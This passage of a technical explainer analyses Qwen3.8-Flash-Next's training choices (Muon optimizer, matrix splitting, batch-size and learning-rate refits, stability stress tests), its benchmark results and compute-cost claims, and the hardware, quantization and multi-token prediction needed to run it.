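Switching the router to Muon later in training caused no instability but brought no significant benefit, so the team used AdamW for the router throughout. The team suggests that Muon helps little here because each row of the router's matrix scores a different expert, and the rows are largely independent.

*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), an outside study, raises doubts about this choice. It reports that using Muon for the rest of a network made the first expert layer much less balanced early in training. Putting the router on AdamW made the imbalance worse, and for a while every token selected some of the same experts. In the study's large-model experiment, loss spikes occurred only when Muon was combined with an AdamW router, although Muon had also produced spikes during tuning at twice the chosen learning rate.

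Qwen compared its two options in its own setup, so its choice may still be right for this model. But it published no measurements of router stability, and differences in the routing or balancing method could explain the disagreement. Other developers' use of AdamW for the router adds little evidence. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026), for example, adopted the practice from recent language models.

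### Why fused matrices have to be split

Training software often stores several matrices as one to speed up multiplication. The query, key and value matrices of an attention layer share a single block of memory, as do the W_gate and W_up matrices of an expert. AdamW is unaffected because it updates each number separately, but Muon would orthogonalize the whole block as one matrix.

Suppose two one-row matrices have the momentum (4, 0) and (0.3, 0). Orthogonalized separately, both become (1, 0). Stacked into one matrix, they become (0.997, 0) and (0.075, 0), so the second matrix barely changes because the first has a larger gradient. Stacking also makes the scaling factor wrong, since it depends on the size of the stack.

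Qwen's team therefore splits the fused matrices, orthogonalizes the parts and puts them back together. Splitting attention and GDN matrices by head improved both the loss and benchmark scores. Splitting the experts' matrices hardly changed the loss but slightly improved benchmark scores.

*Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) found a similar benefit in another model. Splitting queries, keys and values lowered its loss by 0.025, and the unsplit version would have needed 6.8% more tokens to reach the same loss. Splitting further into heads reduced the gain to about 0.017 in a preliminary test. But Qwen found that splitting by head helped, so the best way to split may depend on the model.

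### Larger batches

Searching for the best batch size and learning rate at full scale would take too much compute, so developers fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts the best values for large runs from the results of small ones.

Qwen refitted its formula for batch size and learning rate to the new architecture and the Muon optimizer. The new version gives much larger batches and higher learning rates, and the learning rate falls more slowly with model size. The technical report includes predictions for two test models, but not the formula or the settings of the final run.

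A larger batch averages out more gradient noise but leaves fewer updates for a given number of tokens. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW's results got worse at very large batch sizes, while Muon worked well with up to 100 million tokens per batch. They argue that the dense layers limit the batch size because they process every token. With ten of 512 experts active and perfectly even routing, each expert sees only about 490,000 tokens from a batch of 25.2 million.

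The team tested the batch-size prediction on a model with 10.8 billion parameters, 0.89 billion of them active. It trained each version on 4 trillion tokens and averaged the loss over the last 20 billion:

| Tokens per batch | Loss |
|---|---|
| 12.6 million (Qwen3.5 recipe) | 1.5774 |
| 25.2 million (new prediction) | 1.5702 |
| 37.7 million | 1.5707 |

The predicted batch size lowered the loss by 0.0072 with half as many updates, about 159,000 instead of 317,000. Going to a batch size of 37.7 million made no significant difference. Each run also used a learning rate matched to its batch size, so the gain can't be credited to the batch size alone.

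### Is it better to start with small batches?

Many large training runs start with small batches and enlarge them over time. Early gradients are fairly consistent, so averaging them over a huge batch can waste tokens. Small batches with a matching learning rate also tend to make early training more stable.

Qwen tested this with the same 10.8B model. The batch size started at 6.3 million tokens and rose by 6.3 million at a time, reaching 25.2 million after 524 billion tokens of training. One run kept the usual peak learning rate and the other lowered it to suit the smaller batches. Their final losses were 0.00025 and 0.00035 higher than with a constant batch size, which is within normal variation between runs.

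Gradually increasing the batch size took 18.8% more optimizer steps, although the increase covered only the first 13% of the tokens. The extra updates could give the model a brief advantage once it reached the full batch size, but this advantage disappeared as the learning rate fell. Because the gradual increase improved neither quality nor stability, the team started its production run at the full batch size.

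Khona and colleagues did enlarge their batches gradually, from about 2 million tokens to 50 or 75 million, and they credit this with helping Muon beat AdamW. But their AdamW run used a constant batch of 25 million tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradual increase. Increasing the batch size gradually may also matter more for their final batches, which were larger than Qwen's.

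### The learning rate in a larger model

The second test used a model close to the final one in size, with 156 billion parameters, 7 billion of them active. The team was mainly concerned about instability, so it trained this model on only 419 billion tokens. The average covers seven benchmarks.

| Setting | Tokens per batch | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prediction | 8.4M | 0.00176 | 60.55 |
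| Lower learning rate | 8.4M | 0.00124 | 59.14 |
| Higher learning rate | 8.4M | 0.00249 | 60.10 |
| Larger batch | 10.5M | 0.00201 | 60.06 |
| Qwen3.5 recipe | 4.2M | 0.00068 | 56.41 |

The old recipe scored 4.1 points lower and ended with a loss 0.0078 higher. It was worse on all seven benchmarks, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Again, the two recipes differ in both batch size and learning rate. The old values were also chosen for a different architecture and for AdamW, so the result shows that the recipe needed refitting but doesn't show that Qwen had tuned its older models badly.

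According to Khona and colleagues, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size to keep the random part of each update the same size. By this rule, doubling the batch would allow a learning rate 1.4 times as high. Qwen's new value is 2.6 times as high, so the larger batch explains only part of the increase.

The four runs near the prediction ended within 0.0007 of each other in loss, so the exact values don't seem critical. Qwen's team thinks the differences in their benchmark scores are probably noise too. This is less certain for the run with the lower learning rate, which scored 1.4 points lower, a gap several times the run-to-run noise in the Laguna model's average score.

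### Stress tests

The idea of provoking instability in small models with a high learning rate comes from earlier work. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) showed that this method reproduces two known instabilities, and that remedies used in large models also help small ones.

Qwen's stress tests used a 28-layer model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and kept the raised learning rate constant throughout training. The team counted a step as a loss spike if its loss was more than 0.1 above the median of the surrounding 201 steps. The main comparison used the Qwen3.5 structure with AdamW, the same structure with Muon, and Muon with GR.

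A separate experiment isolated the gate at three times the best learning rate. Both versions used AdamW and the same structure, but one had an extra gate after each normalization. The table shows spikes per 10,000 steps, with dashes where Qwen gives no figure:

| Optimizer and structure | 2× learning rate | 3× | 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, without the gate | 4.3 | 32.0 | 183 |
| AdamW, with the gate | – | 3.2 | – |
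| Muon, without GR | 0.2 | – | – |
| Muon, with GR | 0.2 | – | 0 |

At twice the best learning rate, switching to Muon removed nearly all the spikes, and adding GR made no visible difference. A spike rate of 0.2 probably represents just one or two spikes, too few to tell whether Muon is more stable with or without GR.

At four times the best learning rate, the gradient in the AdamW run exceeded the clipping threshold on 213 of 19,932 steps. Above this threshold, the software scales the gradient down to prevent an oversized update. The gradient never reached the threshold in either Muon run. The Muon run with GR had no loss spikes, but there is no spike count for Muon alone, so we can't tell how much GR contributed.

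The gate test is more informative because it changed only the gate. The gate reduced spikes by 90% and cut the number of times the gradient reached the threshold from 256 to 20, so it helps even without Muon or four residual branches. No published test isolates the effect of the extra branches on stability.

### Why a gate could prevent spikes

Qiu and colleagues explain the gate's effect by proposing that it replaces outliers, whose large values shrink the other channels during normalization. For example, normalizing the vector (1, 1) leaves it unchanged, but normalizing (1, 7) gives (0.2, 1.4), so increasing the second channel reduces the first channel's normalized value from 1 to 0.2.

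Networks often make little use of the outlier itself. In a 24.6B model, the learned scale applied after normalization was close to 1 for most channels but as low as 0.004 for the outlier.

The researchers tested whether outliers were necessary by capping them in a 2B model whose largest values normally reached about 6,000. With a cap of 100 or less, training broke down early. With a cap of 1,000, the loss spiked often and ended 0.006 higher. After they added a gate to attention, the model could train even with a cap of 10, although its loss was 0.003 higher than without the cap. These results suggest that networks need some way to rescale their signals and a gate can partly replace outliers.

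The stress tests fit this explanation. Without the gate, outliers grew almost in proportion to the learning rate, while spikes increased much faster. The gated model's outliers at three times the best learning rate were smaller than the ungated model's at the normal rate.

Muon's effect is harder to explain this way. At twice the best learning rate, the Muon runs had larger maximum activations than the AdamW run but far fewer spikes. Large values therefore don't cause spikes by themselves, and Muon must improve stability by some other mechanism. Qiu and colleagues also leave open why networks need this rescaling.

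### The first 276 billion tokens

The team also compared three full-size runs at the learning rate it used for the released model. All three used the Muon optimizer, with the same learning-rate schedule and the same data in the same order. The last two columns describe the size of the gradient before clipping.

| Run | Loss compared with the first run | Median gradient | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
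| Qwen3.5 structure | – | 0.097 | 0.298 |
| The same with GR | −0.026 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| Full Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | −0.058 | 0.043 | 0.066 |

GR lowered the loss and made the gradients much steadier. Only the run without GR crossed the clipping threshold. This comparison separates the effect of GR from that of Muon, but not the effect of the gate from that of the wider residual stream. The older structure might also have done better with a learning rate tuned for it.

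The full model's further 0.032 drop in loss can't be divided between the refined GR and the n-gram layer, because Qwen published no run with only one of them. The n-gram layer could account for the whole drop, since adding a table at layer 2 lowered the loss by 0.044 in the placement test. Qwen attributes the further improvement in the gradients mainly to the refined GR, which also applies a gate just before the output head.

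The production run continued without qk-clip or SwiGLU-clip, which prevent instability by limiting large values in attention and in the experts. Qwen gives no results for the other two runs beyond 276 billion tokens, so it is unknown whether either would have needed such limits later.

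## How well does the model perform for its cost?

Before post-training, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores about as well as Qwen3.7-Plus, an older Alibaba model that took roughly nine times as much computation to train. After post-training, it does well on office and agent tasks at a low price, as independent tests confirm, but it is weaker on factual knowledge. It is unclear how much of this comes from the architecture, because Qwen also changed the training recipe and may have changed the data.

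### The base models

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares three base models on 14 benchmarks. All the scores are Qwen's own. The table shows nine of the benchmarks and the mean score across all 14.

| Benchmark | Flash-Next (125B, 6B active) | Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | Qwen3.7-Plus (397B, 17B active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.36 | 87.51 | 90.43 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.23 | 68.60 | 70.90 |
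| SuperGPQA | 51.36 | 44.86 | 48.42 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.42 | 45.01 | 51.52 |
| GSM8K | 93.29 | 93.18 | 92.95 |
| MATH | 72.78 | 60.54 | 74.38 |
| MultiPL-E | 79.09 | 74.50 | 81.68 |
| SWEBench-Pretrain | 50.99 | 41.66 | 49.24 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in many languages) | 89.33 | 86.37 | 85.42 |
| Mean of all 14 | 76.8 | 72.1 | 76.2 |

Flash-Next leads Qwen3.7-Plus on eight benchmarks and trails on six, by at most 2.6 points. Half of the 14 differences are smaller than one point, so the two models are roughly level. The clearest gains are on MGSM and SuperGPQA, and the clearest losses are on MultiPL-E and MATH.

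Flash-Next's lead over Qwen3.8-27B is more convincing. It scores higher on all 14 benchmarks, by 4.7 points on average and 12.2 on MATH, although it uses less than a quarter as many parameters per token. On GSM8K, where both models score above 93, the gap is only 0.11 points.

SWEBench-Pretrain is a coding test in which the model gets a description of a bug and the relevant files, and writes a fix. Unusually, the score measures how closely the text of the fix resembles the reference solution, not whether the fix works.

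Small differences also depend on the test setup. In its comparison of sparse and full attention, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that the sparse version of Flash-Next scores 72.3 on EvalPlus and 81.1 on MMMLU. In the final comparison, the base model scores 78.76 and 84.86 on the same benchmarks. A different checkpoint or prompt could explain the higher scores, but Qwen doesn't comment on them.

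### Where the one-ninth figure comes from

Training arithmetic is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Flash-Next has 6/17 of the active parameters of Qwen3.7-Plus and used about a third of the tokens:

C_new / C_old ≈ (6/17) × (1/3) ≈ 0.118, or about 1/8.5

Rounding 6/17 to a third gives the published ninth. The result is also sensitive to the share of tokens, which is rounded too. If the true share were 30%, the ratio would be 1/9.4, and at 37% it would be 1/7.7. Qwen hasn't published either model's token count, so outsiders can't make the estimate more precise.

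At launch, 凤凰网科技 reported Alibaba's claim that training costs fell by nearly 90%, which is the same one-ninth ratio expressed as a saving. Some press accounts instead described it as a saving relative to Qwen3.8-27B. Flash-Next has two ninths of that model's active parameters (6 billion against 27 billion), so its training would cost one ninth as much only if it had also trained on half as many tokens. Qwen gives no token count for the 27B model.

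### What the estimate leaves out

The formula leaves out the arithmetic that attention uses to compare tokens with each other. With full attention, these comparisons add only about 5% to Flash-Next's arithmetic for sequences of 4K tokens, but at 256K tokens they take more than three times as much arithmetic as the parameters do.

Long sequences also narrow the gap in training arithmetic between the models. If Qwen3.7-Plus has the same layout as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Flash-Next needs about half as much arithmetic per token as Qwen3.7-Plus, rather than a third, when training on full 256K sequences with full attention. The effect on total training arithmetic depends on how much of the training used long sequences. Flash-Next's two sparse-attention stages used about 202 billion tokens in long sequences, but Qwen gives no figure for the rest of continued pretraining.

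The one-ninth ratio also leaves out experiments, which is a larger omission. By the same formula, the 12 runs that tested the batch size, the learning rate and the full-size design took about as much arithmetic as training Flash-Next on 6 trillion tokens. The many smaller ablations would add to that. Qwen3.7-Plus must have needed experiments too, but there are no figures for them, so the ratio compares only the final pretraining runs.

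The estimate also excludes post-training, for which Qwen reports no compute. And a nearly 90% saving in arithmetic could mean a smaller saving in GPU time or money.

### Was it the architecture?

The comparison with Qwen3.7-Plus doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because Flash-Next was also trained with a different optimizer, a different learning rate and larger batches than the Qwen3.5 recipe prescribed. In Qwen's test on the 156B model, refitting only the batch size and learning rate raised the benchmark average by 4.1 points, several times the average gap between Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus.

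The data could matter as much. A model that matches its predecessor after training on a third of the tokens may have had better data, for example because the developers removed more poor text or added more worked solutions. The technical report gives the sequence lengths and the token counts of individual experiments, but not the sources of the data or the mixture of subjects and languages. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data and methods of Qwen's larger model from the same month as undisclosed.

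The best evidence for the architecture is the full-size comparison on identical data, where the complete design reached a loss 0.058 lower than the Qwen3.5 structure's after 276 billion tokens. Qwen's team says this improvement brought Flash-Next level with Qwen3.7-Plus, but the team published no benchmark scores for these runs. Training the older structure to the end on the same data would show how much the new design contributes. Without that run, one ninth is a fair estimate for the design, training recipe and data combined.

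### Alibaba's scores after post-training

yobo2u, in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ*, reproduces the model card's results for the finished model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash here is the version of 31 July 2026, with 284 billion parameters and 13 billion active. Claude Opus 4.6 is an Anthropic model, run at its maximum reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
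|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (agentic coding) | 58.7 | 42.2 | 16.5 | 54.4 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (agentic coding) | 62.5 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole programs) | 48.1 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| CoWorkBench (office work) | 73.9 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 45.1 | 68.2 |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 55.7 | 33.4 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 36.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
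| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35.9 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 40.0 |
| AndroidWorld (using a phone) | 84.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 | – | 62.0 |

Among the text benchmarks with scores for both models in each comparison, Flash-Next beats Opus 4.6 on eight of nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on nine of 11, and Qwen3.7-Plus on all 12.

Several of these comparisons are less direct than they appear. Alibaba advertised a 9.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The Qwen team corrected faulty tasks in that benchmark and retested the other models, but used the officially published score for Opus. CoWorkBench is Qwen's own benchmark. For DeepSWE, the team ran the models with two harnesses, the software that lets a model edit files and run commands, and reported the higher score. On MathVision, a visual mathematics test, the team used one fixed prompt for its own model and the better of two for the others,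 which favored the other models.

Alibaba also described the model as close to Claude Opus 4.8. The model card has no scores for Opus 4.8, and the launch coverage gives margins only against the older Opus 4.6.

These results also show how much post-training matters. The base versions of Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus performed about equally, but on DeepSWE the finished Flash-Next scores 58.7 and the finished Qwen3.7-Plus scores 16.5. The base version of Qwen3.8-27B was behind that of Qwen3.7-Plus on 11 of 14 benchmarks, but its finished version is ahead on nine of the 12 text benchmarks, even though it lacks Flash-Next's four-branch stream and n-gram tables. Newer post-training is the most likely explanation, so Flash-Next's large leads on agent tasks are weak evidence of how good its architecture is.

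### Independent results

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines the results of its own tests into its Intelligence Index. The firm's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* scores Flash-Next at 40 on version 4.3 of the index. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 32.

| Test | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office work, Elo rating) | 1,587 | 1,178 |
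| GDPval-AA v2 (real-world work tasks, Elo rating) | 1,647 | 1,308 |
| AutomationBench-AA (work in business software) | 56% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 (coding and command-line tasks) | 25% | 5% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 (reasoning over long texts) | 80% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38% | 36% |
| GDP.pdf (reasoning about documents) | 16% | 9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51% | 54% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 11% | 15% |
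| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability) | −10 | −4 |

Elo ratings rank models by comparing their work. Flash-Next's 339-point lead on GDPval-AA means that evaluators would be expected to prefer its work about 88% of the time.

The model is weak in physics, scientific programming and factual recall. AA-Omniscience subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer, so a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. Alibaba's model card has no comparable test. In Han and colleagues' tests of n-gram tables, Flash-Next also did worse on little-known facts than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

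There is little sign that Alibaba inflated its figures. Humanity's Last Exam is the only benchmark in both sets, and the model scored slightly higher in the independent test (38) than in Alibaba's (35.9). The independent results are less favorable mainly because they cover factual knowledge and research physics, and use harder agent tests.

Hands-on reports add little. 量子位 tried the hosted Qwen3.8-Flash on two office jobs for its article *实测比DeepSeek便宜的Qwen 3.8 Flash，卷飞了*. The model turned a long camera brief into posts for four social networks in under two minutes, though one post was too long for its platform. It also turned an error-filled meeting transcript into a summary, a task table and an email in under four minutes. The reporters found the conclusions and task assignments accurate, but they didn't give the same jobs to another model.

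### Cheap tokens, but many of them

凤凰网科技 reported launch prices for Alibaba's hosted service of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens. A day later, 财联社's *不再卷低价，“量大管饱”才是大模型新的“分水岭”* (2026) gave 0.8 and 2.7 yuan. The widely repeated claim that the hosted model costs a third as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash is true only during DeepSeek's peak hours. At other times it costs two thirds as much, according to the launch text in 紫牛新闻's *全新架构，极致性价比！阿里千问Qwen3.8-Flash发布并开源* (2026).

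财联社 argues that buyers should look at the total cost of a task, including waiting time and repeated attempts, rather than the price per token. The figures from Artificial Analysis show how much this matters:

| | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $0.15 | $2.00 |
| Price per million cached input tokens | $0.016 | $0.20 |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.47 | $10.00 |
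| Output tokens per task | 108,000 | 44,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.37 | $1.79 |
| Time per task | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 245 million | 89 million |
| Cost of the whole index | $363 | $2,086 |

Sonnet 5's output tokens cost 21 times as much as Flash-Next's, but its tasks cost only about five times as much. The gap is smaller per task because Flash-Next generates two and a half times as many output tokens and processes far more input. Output accounts for only about $0.05 of Flash-Next's $0.37 cost per task. The remaining $0.32 would buy about 2 million uncached input tokens or 20 million cached ones. If the same share of both models' input was cached, Flash-Next processed about three times as much input as Sonnet 5.

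Input grows so large because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* describes the same pattern in Qwen's largest model, which took 64 steps per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 14 for its predecessor, and whose input grew fifteenfold.

Users can lower the reasoning effort, which is at its highest setting by default. Qwen warns that this doesn't always save time on agent tasks, because the model may fail and retry more often with less reasoning.

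### Where it stood in late 2026

Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index aren't comparable. In August, version 4.1.1 combined nine tests. By 7 September, version 4.3 had dropped GPQA Diamond and added two tests of professional work. It also replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and moved to a new version of Terminal-Bench, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports a score of 52 for the dense model on the August version, so Flash-Next's 40 doesn't show that it performs worse.

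Flash-Next probably has an August score too. LLMBase, a site that collects model data, lists an intelligence score of 55.8 for it without naming the source. The prices LLMBase lists match those of Artificial Analysis exactly, so the score may well come from the older index. If so, Flash-Next was nearly four points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B and level with Qwen3.8 Max and Claude Opus 4.8, which The Decoder puts at 56. That would support Alibaba's claim about Opus 4.8.

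Even so, the model had strong competition from the day of its release, when the Chinese company Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 at $0.09 per task, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GLM-5.3-Flash scores 57 on the intelligence index* (2026). That cost comes from the August tests, so it isn't directly comparable with Flash-Next's $0.37. The dense 27B model was also impressive for its size. Willison (2026) noted in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and came within a point of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters.

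By December 2026, Flash-Next was well behind the strongest proprietary models but still compared well with much larger models from the summer. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September revision of Qwen's largest 3.8 model a score of 34 at $10.03 per task. If both scores use the same index version, Flash-Next scored six points higher at about 1/27 of the cost.

GDPval-AA allows a rough comparison with other models, although its ratings can shift as new models are added. In August, Claude Opus 5 was rated 1,852, Qwen3.8 Max 1,739 and Kimi K3 1,685. Flash-Next was later rated 1,647, close to Kimi K3. The gap between Flash-Next and Opus 5 implies that evaluators would prefer Opus 5's work about three times out of four.

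## What does it take to run the model?

At its original precision, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needs about 360 GB for its weights, more than a single 288 GB GPU can hold. A 4-bit version runs on one 96 GB workstation card, because the n-gram table can stay in the computer's ordinary memory. Most users can also rent the model cheaply from Alibaba. The licence limits who may sell access to it.

### Where the 360 GB goes

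In BF16, at two bytes per parameter, the backbone takes about 250 GB, the n-gram table 102 GB and the MTP module 8 GB. Quantized versions store the weights in fewer bits, usually with a scaling factor for each small block of values.

The table compares the original with three quantized versions. lesj0610 gives the sizes of the original and one 4-bit version, and vLLM gives the size of Qwen's official FP8 version. LMSYS describes the other 4-bit version, which comes from RadixArk, the company where the SGLang team works.

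| Version | N-gram table | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 102 GB | 258 GB | 360 GB |
| FP8, from Qwen | 51 GB | 134 GB | 186 GB |
| 4-bit, from lesj0610 | 102 GB | 84 GB | 186 GB |
| 4-bit, from RadixArk | 51 GB | 84 GB | 135 GB |

lesj0610's 4-bit version is as large as the FP8 one because it keeps the n-gram table in BF16. Both 4-bit versions use NVFP4, a format from NVIDIA that averages about 4.5 bits per value including the scaling factors. At that rate, the 121 billion expert parameters take 68 GB. The other 8 billion, at two bytes each, take 16 GB, which accounts for the 84 GB.

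The accelerator has to hold the weights in the "everything else" column. The lookup table can go in host memory because the software can fetch its rows ahead of time. When LMSYS moved the BF16 table off four H200 GPUs, the weights on each GPU shrank from 90 GB to 65 GB. The freed memory raised the cache's capacity from 1.84 million tokens to 3.28 million, enough for twelve conversations of the full native length instead of seven.

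vLLM asks for at least 51 GB of host memory plus some headroom, which is the size of an 8-bit table. A BF16 table needs twice as much.

### The smallest tested setups

These are some of the smallest setups that the developers of vLLM and SGLang have tested:

| Hardware | Memory per device | Version | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Nvidia GB300 GPUs | 288 GB | BF16 | vLLM |
| 1 Nvidia GB300 GPU | 288 GB | FP8 | vLLM |
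| 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs | 80 GB | FP8, table in host memory | vLLM |
| 1 AMD MI355X GPU | 288 GB | 4-bit | vLLM |
| 1 Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 card | 96 GB | 4-bit, table in host memory | LMSYS |
| 2 Nvidia DGX Spark computers | 128 GB | 4-bit, table split between them | LMSYS |
| 1 Nvidia DGX Spark computer | 128 GB | 4-bit, table on the SSD | LMSYS |

On eight GPUs, the FP8 version needs expert parallelism, in which each GPU holds 64 whole experts from every layer. Cutting every matrix into eight pieces fails because the pieces don't fit the blocks of 128 values that share a scaling factor. Helix, which sells AI infrastructure, avoided an eight-way split on a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards by running two copies of the FP8 model on four cards each.

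A setup that can load the model may not be able to handle the longest texts the model accepts. vLLM's test started the model with the 262,144-token limit but did not include a request of that length.

### Running it on a personal computer

LMSYS's RTX PRO 6000 setup needs the card and at least 64 GB of free system RAM. NVIDIA lists a minimum of 130 GB of GPU memory for another 4-bit version, so LMSYS's setup needs unusually little GPU memory.

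A DGX Spark has one pool of 128 GB that its processor and GPU share. Moving the n-gram table to "host memory" therefore frees nothing, and the 135 GB version doesn't fit. LMSYS instead leave the table in a file on the SSD and read rows from it as the model needs them. Their measured speeds, in output tokens per second, were:

| Hardware | One request, with MTP | One request, without MTP | Many requests, without MTP |
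|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 148 | 83 | 861 (64 requests) |
| Two DGX Sparks | 47 | – | 253 (96 requests) |
| One DGX Spark | 27.5 | 15.9 | 83 (24 requests) |

The single card has little memory for conversations. Because a GDN memory can't be rewound, SGLang by default reserves room for five copies per active conversation. These copies take about 0.55 GiB, as much as the KV cache for 23,000 tokens. With these defaults, the card could serve only three conversations at once with MTP, or 12 without it. LMSYS raised the limits to 16 with MTP and 64 without it by keeping fewer copies and storing them at lower precision.

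The 16-conversation setup has cache space for only 78,000 tokens, or about 4,900 per conversation. Allowing fewer conversations would leave more space for text.

People whose computers have less memory can use more compressed files. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF* offers versions labelled from 1-bit to 16-bit for llama.cpp, a program popular on personal computers. Willison ran files of 72.5 GB and 78.9 GB on one DGX Spark. The smaller file is labelled 1-bit, but if it contains all 180 billion parameters, it averages about 3.2 bits for each, so the labels are a poor guide to file size. IntuitionLabs says Unsloth's versions need at least about 75 GB of memory.

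Quantization can reduce the model's quality, but there is little evidence of how much. Qwen describes the FP8 version's results as nearly identical to the original's. RadixArk's 4-bit version scored 96.9% on GSM8K in LMSYS's tests with thinking turned off. GSM8K problems are short, so the score doesn't show how well the version handles long text, where one user reported poor results from a 4-bit version. For the smallest files, Willison's evidence is a set of the model's drawings of pelicans on bicycles.

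### How multi-token prediction works

Speculative decoding tries to produce several tokens, instead of one, each time the hardware reads the weights. With the MTP module, it works like this:

1. The module takes the main model's latest internal vector and the newest token, and drafts the next token.
2. It continues from its own draft, usually until it has three or four tokens.
3. The main model processes all the drafts in one pass, which gives its own prediction at every position.
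4. The software checks the drafts from left to right. At the first one it rejects, it substitutes a token from the main model and discards the remaining drafts.
5. If it accepts every draft, the same pass also provides one extra token.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the software always picks the most probable token:

| Position | Draft | Main model's choice | Result |
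|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra | Canberra | Accepted |
| 2 | , | , | Accepted |
| 3 | which | a | Rejected and replaced by "a" |
| 4 | has | – | Discarded |

One pass of the main model has produced three tokens, "Canberra, a". The fourth draft is useless because it continued from "which". If all four drafts had been right, the pass would have produced five tokens.

When the software samples tokens at random, it can't simply compare top choices. In the standard method, if the module gave the drafted token x a probability of q(x) and the main model gives it p(x), the software accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). The total chance of producing x is then

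min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

For example, suppose the module gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, while the main model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The software accepts a drafted A two thirds of the time, so A comes out with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. When it rejects A, it outputs B instead, which raises B's probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The output follows the main model's probabilities exactly, so poor drafts slow generation without lowering its quality.

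The module has a single layer, which keeps drafting fast, and Qwen trained it to predict several steps ahead.

### How many drafts survive?

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that, with four drafting steps, the mean accepted length across five benchmarks was 4.07 tokens with QSA and 4.06 with full attention. With QSA, the length ranged from 3.47 on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, to 4.30 on MATH.

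The technical report doesn't define accepted length, but its figure of about 4.07 is more than the four drafted tokens, so it must include the token that the main model adds. The main model therefore accepted about 3.07 of the four drafted tokens on average. If each drafted token had the same chance of acceptance once those before it were accepted, that chance would be about 90%.

Acceptance of drafted tokens is lower when the model reasons at length before answering, which it does by default. With three drafted tokens, the maximum is four tokens per pass. On two DGX Sparks, LMSYS measured 3.5 to 3.7 tokens per pass with thinking off and about 2.5 with thinking on.

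The speedup is also smaller than the accepted length. On the RTX PRO 6000, each pass yielded about 3.3 tokens, but the time per token fell only from 11.4 to 5.9 milliseconds. Each round of drafting and checking must therefore have taken about 19.5 milliseconds, 1.7 times as long as an ordinary step. One likely reason is that checking several tokens at once uses more experts. A single token uses ten of the 512 in each layer, and four tokens would use about 39 if their experts were chosen at random.

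MTP helps less with more users, because an ordinary step already shares its reads among many tokens. At 16 simultaneous requests, MTP raised the card's throughput by 17%, from 524 to 613 tokens per second.

### Reusing the index between drafts

The MTP module also uses QSA, so it would normally search the whole context for every drafted token. According to LMSYS, SGLang avoids this by running the indexer when the module processes the tokens the main model has just accepted, a pass that is needed anyway. The module keeps the selection for the last accepted token and reuses it for the rest of the round, adding only the newly drafted positions. With three drafting steps, this reduces the module's searches from three to one.

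The reused selection stays accurate because the current position has moved by only a few tokens. Qwen's results of 4.07 and 4.06 support this, since the QSA version reused its selections and still matched full attention. The main model runs its own searches when it checks the drafts.

### Three kinds of speed claim

Qwen's kernel speedups of 7.6 times in prefill and 4.9 times in decode apply only to the attention module. The vLLM and SGLang guides still attribute higher figures of 10.2 and 6.6 times to Qwen, without explaining the difference.

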